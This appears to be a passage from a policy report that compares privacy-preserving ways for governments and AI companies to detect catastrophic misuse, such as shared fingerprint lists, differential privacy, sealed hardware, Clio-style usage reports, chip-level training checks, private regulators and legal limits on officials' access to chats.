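Technology companies already cooperate against child sexual abuse without giving a government all their users' data. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) review an image at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a shared list. By the end of 2025, 78 companies were voluntarily using the list, which held more than 12.1 million fingerprints, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Each company compares the list with files on its own servers.

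Fingerprints work for abuse images because each image is a fixed file that almost no one can legally have. They can find only close copies of known files, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). A question about viruses can be worded in thousands of ways, and it may be dangerous from one person and routine from another. Fingerprints would be more useful for copied jailbreaks or the genetic sequences of known pathogens. AI companies already share collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

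Whoever controls the list also decides what companies search for. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that governments could order companies to look for other material, such as the work of political activists. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to use private set intersection to find known abuse images that people uploaded from their devices. It abandoned the plan after privacy groups objected, and said in 2023 that it could not have built the system without endangering users' security and privacy, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024).

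Private matching hides the list as well as the customers' data, so customers can't tell whether someone has added a protest leaflet to the list. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem at Google with a design that outsiders can audit, described in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*.

A programme called Lantern is closer to the case of A, B and C, because its members share details of suspicious accounts. By the end of 2025 it had 31 members, including three financial institutions. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, members shared 983,602 items that year. Only 6,941 of these were account details, and most of the rest were web addresses and fingerprints. Members must investigate for themselves before they act, and Lantern does not close accounts automatically. In one case, information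 from Meta led the payment company Block to 18 accounts apparently used to buy or sell abuse material.

Lantern stores data in one shared place, on a platform that Meta runs, so a breach would expose accounts that companies suspected. But it holds far less data than a merged system would. Members deleted 44,210 items in 2025, partly to comply with Lantern's limits on how long they may keep data.

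AI companies have started something similar. An agreement between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum covers information about "potential threat actors", though the forum does not mention comparing customer lists. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Sharing this information protects the companies' business as well as public safety, and the companies may be less eager to share evidence that embarrasses them. The forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators.

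### Bringing the question to the data

If officials read a company's records on the company's premises, a thief who broke into their agency would find notes but no copy of a model. Placing 20 officials at each of the five frontier developers, at $200,000 a year per official, would cost $20 million a year. That is twice the budget of the US center that tests frontier models, but tiny compared with what the companies spend. Inspection would still have the two weaknesses Bennett describes, selective disclosure by companies and regulatory capture.

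Officials could also send a question to each company and receive only the answer. An independent board would approve a short program, the company would run it on its own computers, and the board and the company would each keep a record. England has used a similar system, OpenSAFELY, for health research since 2020. Researchers send code to run on patients' records but cannot browse or download them, and the public can see a log of what they ran.

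Even totals can expose someone. An official could ask how many people at a laboratory had asked about a certain virus, then repeat the question without one employee. If the answer fell from 12 to 11, that employee had asked. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε):

probability of any answer with the person included ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × its probability without them

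Differential privacy suits broad questions about how people use AI but is almost no help in finding one attacker, because it limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer. When the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, including one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.105, or about 10%. The usual method for counts then adds noise with an average size of about 1/ε, or 10, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but makes a count of three useless. Repeated questions weaken the protection, since 100 such questions can add up to an ε of 10.

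Linking company data with state records is harder, because neither side can answer the question from its own data. Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector*, worked with a government body that joins citizens' tax, health and other records. At present a board of scientists, lawyers and privacy specialists approves each project, but the body then receives far more personal data than the project needs. The researchers built a system that gives the body only the records of people who appear in every dataset, with codes instead of names.

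The system needs an exact shared identifier, because matching misspelled names or old addresses takes much more computing. The government body also wanted a way to re-identify people under strict legal conditions, for example to correct errors or help the police. A later government that wanted to watch people would probably start by loosening those conditions.

### Sealed computers

Secure hardware could compare the content of chats from different companies, which private matching can't do. Some chips can seal off part of their memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. These chips also sign a statement of which program is running. Companies A, B and C could check that statement before sending in encrypted chats. An AI running inside the sealed memory might detect that data analysed in a chat from C came from an experiment planned in a chat from B. It would release a short alert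 and delete everything else.

This method might catch someone who uses false names and gives each company a harmless-looking fragment. It would have to read an enormous number of chats and would raise many false alarms. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried it for this purpose. The messaging app Signal has used sealed hardware since 2017 for the simpler job of showing users which of their contacts have accounts.

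Google considered such hardware for its password tool and found it efficient, but worried about flaws in the chips and about "side channels", clues such as how long a calculation takes. In 2018, researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract secrets from Intel's sealed memory. A similar flaw would bring back the single point of failure, because chats from all three companies would be in the same place while the AI read them.

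### Reports about groups of users

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses Claude to study how people use Claude. It summarises each chat, groups similar summaries, writes a description of each group without private details, and arranges the groups by topic. It leaves out groups that are too small, and another check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts can then see common uses, such as help with computer code, without reading the chats.

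Clio also found a network of accounts that reviewers had missed. The accounts were using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single chat broke the rules. This partly answers the worry that officials can find only patterns they have thought to look for. But to act on the discovery, a few authorised staff had to be able to trace the chats back to the accounts, so users' privacy still depended on Anthropic's internal controls.

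A government could require every large AI company to publish reports like these. They would give officials the usage figures that Stein and colleagues want, with little loss of privacy for users. But the rule that protects people by leaving small groups out of the reports would also leave out a lone attacker, and a company could choose categories that made its product look safe.

### Checking how companies use their chips

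Officials can look for secret training runs without reading any chats. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on, while the developer keeps a record of its training. An inspector could take a few chips, repeat small parts of the training on a trusted computer, and check that the results matched the fingerprints. The inspector's agency would not have to take away the model or the training data.

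Random checks can work well even in a huge data centre. If a company uses 2% of its chips for a hidden run and inspectors test 150 chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the hidden chips is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

They would also have time, because 2,000 chips each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 145 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

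The plan requires inspectors to know where the chips are, and chipmakers to add features that companies can't disable. It is still a proposal, and no government is publicly known to require it. It would not show whether someone was using a finished model to do harm. Monitoring hardware measurements, the simpler method described earlier, could detect training but would reveal less about what the developer was training.

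### Private regulators and a FINRA for AI

Outside auditors keep company files away from the government, but under the White House Accord they report only to the company's own board. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private overseers more power. Elected governments would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set detailed rules, monitor compliance and impose penalties.

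The proposal addresses two weaknesses that Hadfield and Clark see in existing regulation: governments lack technical expertise, and industry bodies make value judgments that should be left to voters. Competition would encourage private regulators to invent better tools, such as AI that automatically samples a bank's transactions. A regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each. Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI, both companies that such a system would regulate.

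A company might hire the most lenient regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose which agency rated their bonds. Governments would have to revoke the licences of lenient regulators, which requires some of the expertise they were trying to buy. The danger is greater with only five frontier developers, because a regulator that lost one client might lose a fifth or more of its market. Governments could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning regulators to companies and changing them every few years.

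In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a single body to check the safety of AI models, modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the new regulator would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. AI companies had complained that the government was making up its rules case by case. In June, for example, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models.

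Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a similar plan that week. The industry would pay for a standards body under federal oversight, and independent technical experts would review models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Their support may show that the plan is practical, or that they expected to have a lot of influence over it. Trump had not yet reviewed the administration's version, and in September he announced the voluntary Accord.

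It was unclear how the administration's proposed body would test models. Copying FINRA would not necessarily avoid pooling data, since FINRA searches billions of transactions from across the industry. The law creating the body would have to specify whether it could collect user data.

A single body would also put one institution in charge of all oversight. Several overseers using different AI models and sources of evidence would be less likely to all miss the same problem. Companies would have to answer more questions, and the overseers might disagree. But a president or company that wanted to hide a dangerous test result would have to silence more than one of them.

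It has become harder to protect US overseers from the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. A private regulator would still be partly exposed to this problem if an agency under presidential control could revoke its licence. The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, which is another reason to send them the same findings.

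### Asking legislators first

Lawmakers could require agencies to get their approval before using AI to search large amounts of personal data. San Francisco introduced a similar rule in 2019, requiring its elected Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology. Such rules give the public a say, though voters can also weaken them. In 2024, San Francisco voters allowed the police to try out some new technology before the board approves it.

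Legislators could not examine every system. US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, including several hundred they classed as "high-impact", according to Caputo. The approval requirement would have to cover only the most powerful systems, such as any that joined user data with state records.

An agency could also get approval for one model and then replace it with another. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new public process when an update in effect changes the rule that the system applies. Under this proposal, courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had properly audited its AI. If Australia had required such a file for Robodebt, the government would have had to write down its income-averaging method and test it before sending hundreds of thousands of letters.

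### Legal limits on what officials can do

The law can also limit officials' access to data that companies hold. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers. De Mello Barreto notes that it did so partly because the law did not let the government see those records without legal process. He suggests stronger limits for AI chats, which are more intimate than bank records. Automated systems would look only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could not send the government unflagged chats in bulk.

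Each safeguard would have helped the novelist whose question about poisoning a reservoir later brought her to the attention of immigration officers:

- **Purpose limitation:** Officers could use her chats only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of something else.
- **Deletion dates:** The agency would have destroyed her file when it closed the case or soon afterwards, unless a judge had ordered it to keep the file.
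- **Warrants:** The officers would have needed to convince a judge that they had good reason to look at her records.
- **Logged access:** An independent inspector could have seen who searched for her and why.
- **A right to sue:** She could have taken the agency to court for using her chats unlawfully.

Deletion is the hardest of these for a later government to reverse. A new president can withdraw a policy and a new legislature can repeal a law, but neither can search deleted files. However, investigators may also lose evidence whose importance would have become clear only later, as sometimes happens with banks' old reports.

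Logs are useful only if someone reads them. The intruders who broke into the Homeland Security Information Network deleted logs, and police who search Flock's cameras often give reasons too vague to check. An agency should therefore immediately send an independent inspector a copy of each log entry, including a case number the inspector can look up.

People cannot sue over a search they never hear about. US wiretap law generally requires the government to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end, although a judge can postpone the notice. A similar rule could cover searches of chats. The law should also set a fixed payment for each violation, because it is hard to put a price on an official reading someone's private thoughts. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that people whose rights under the Privacy Act had been violated could not collect the Act's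 $1,000 minimum unless they proved actual damages.

### Which risks remain

| Design | Surveillance of the public | Concentration of power | Single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private matching | Reduced, unless someone abuses the lists | Remains if one office controls the lists | Reduced, because there is no joint file to steal |
| Inspection on company premises | Reduced | Remains if there is one inspectorate | Less to steal, but inspectors can share a blind spot |
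| Questions sent to the data | Reduced if an independent board approves them | Remains if one office asks and approves | Less to steal, but a bad question can mislead everyone |
| Secure hardware | Reduced while the chip and program are sound | Remains if one office chooses the program | Remains |
| Reports about groups | Greatly reduced | Reduced if the reports are public | Reduced |
| Checks on computing use | Almost none | Remains if only one office gets the results | Remains if every chip has the same flaw |
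| Several public or private overseers | Depends on what they collect | Reduced | Reduced if they work independently |
| Legislative approval | Reduced if legislators refuse intrusive systems | Reduced | Remains |
| Legal limits | Reduced while officials obey them | Reduced if courts are independent | Deletion leaves less to steal |

### Slower answers and missed patterns

A central store would often be faster, because an official could search it in seconds, while a question for five companies might wait days for a board's approval. The calculations need not take long, as the 170-second test shows. In an emergency, the law could let officials ask a narrow question immediately and require the board to review it within a day or two. If officials often claimed an emergency without good reason, the board could take that power away.

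Separate records also make unexpected discoveries harder. With a central archive, an investigator can follow an odd detail from one company's records to another's without knowing in advance what it means. Systems like Clio can find surprising patterns within a company, and secure hardware might help find some that cross companies, but neither would let an investigator explore as freely. Officials would miss some cases that a merged system could catch, though nobody knows how many because no government is known to have run one.

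The most serious objection to these designs is that they depend on companies being honest. Company B could leave a valuable customer off its list or run an official's question on an altered copy of its records. Private matching protects the data companies enter but can't show that they entered all of it. Even companies that mean well may send poor information. More than 10% of the reports that technology companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 lacked enough information to tell where the offence had happened.

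Officials can make cheating riskier. They could require each company to send them a daily fingerprint of its logs, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would show if anyone changed the logs later. Inspectors could also open test accounts, ask questions that should raise an alarm, and check whether those accounts appeared on the company's list. A company that removed real customers from the list would risk removing a test account too. A merged system would need the same checks, since it would also get its data from the companies.
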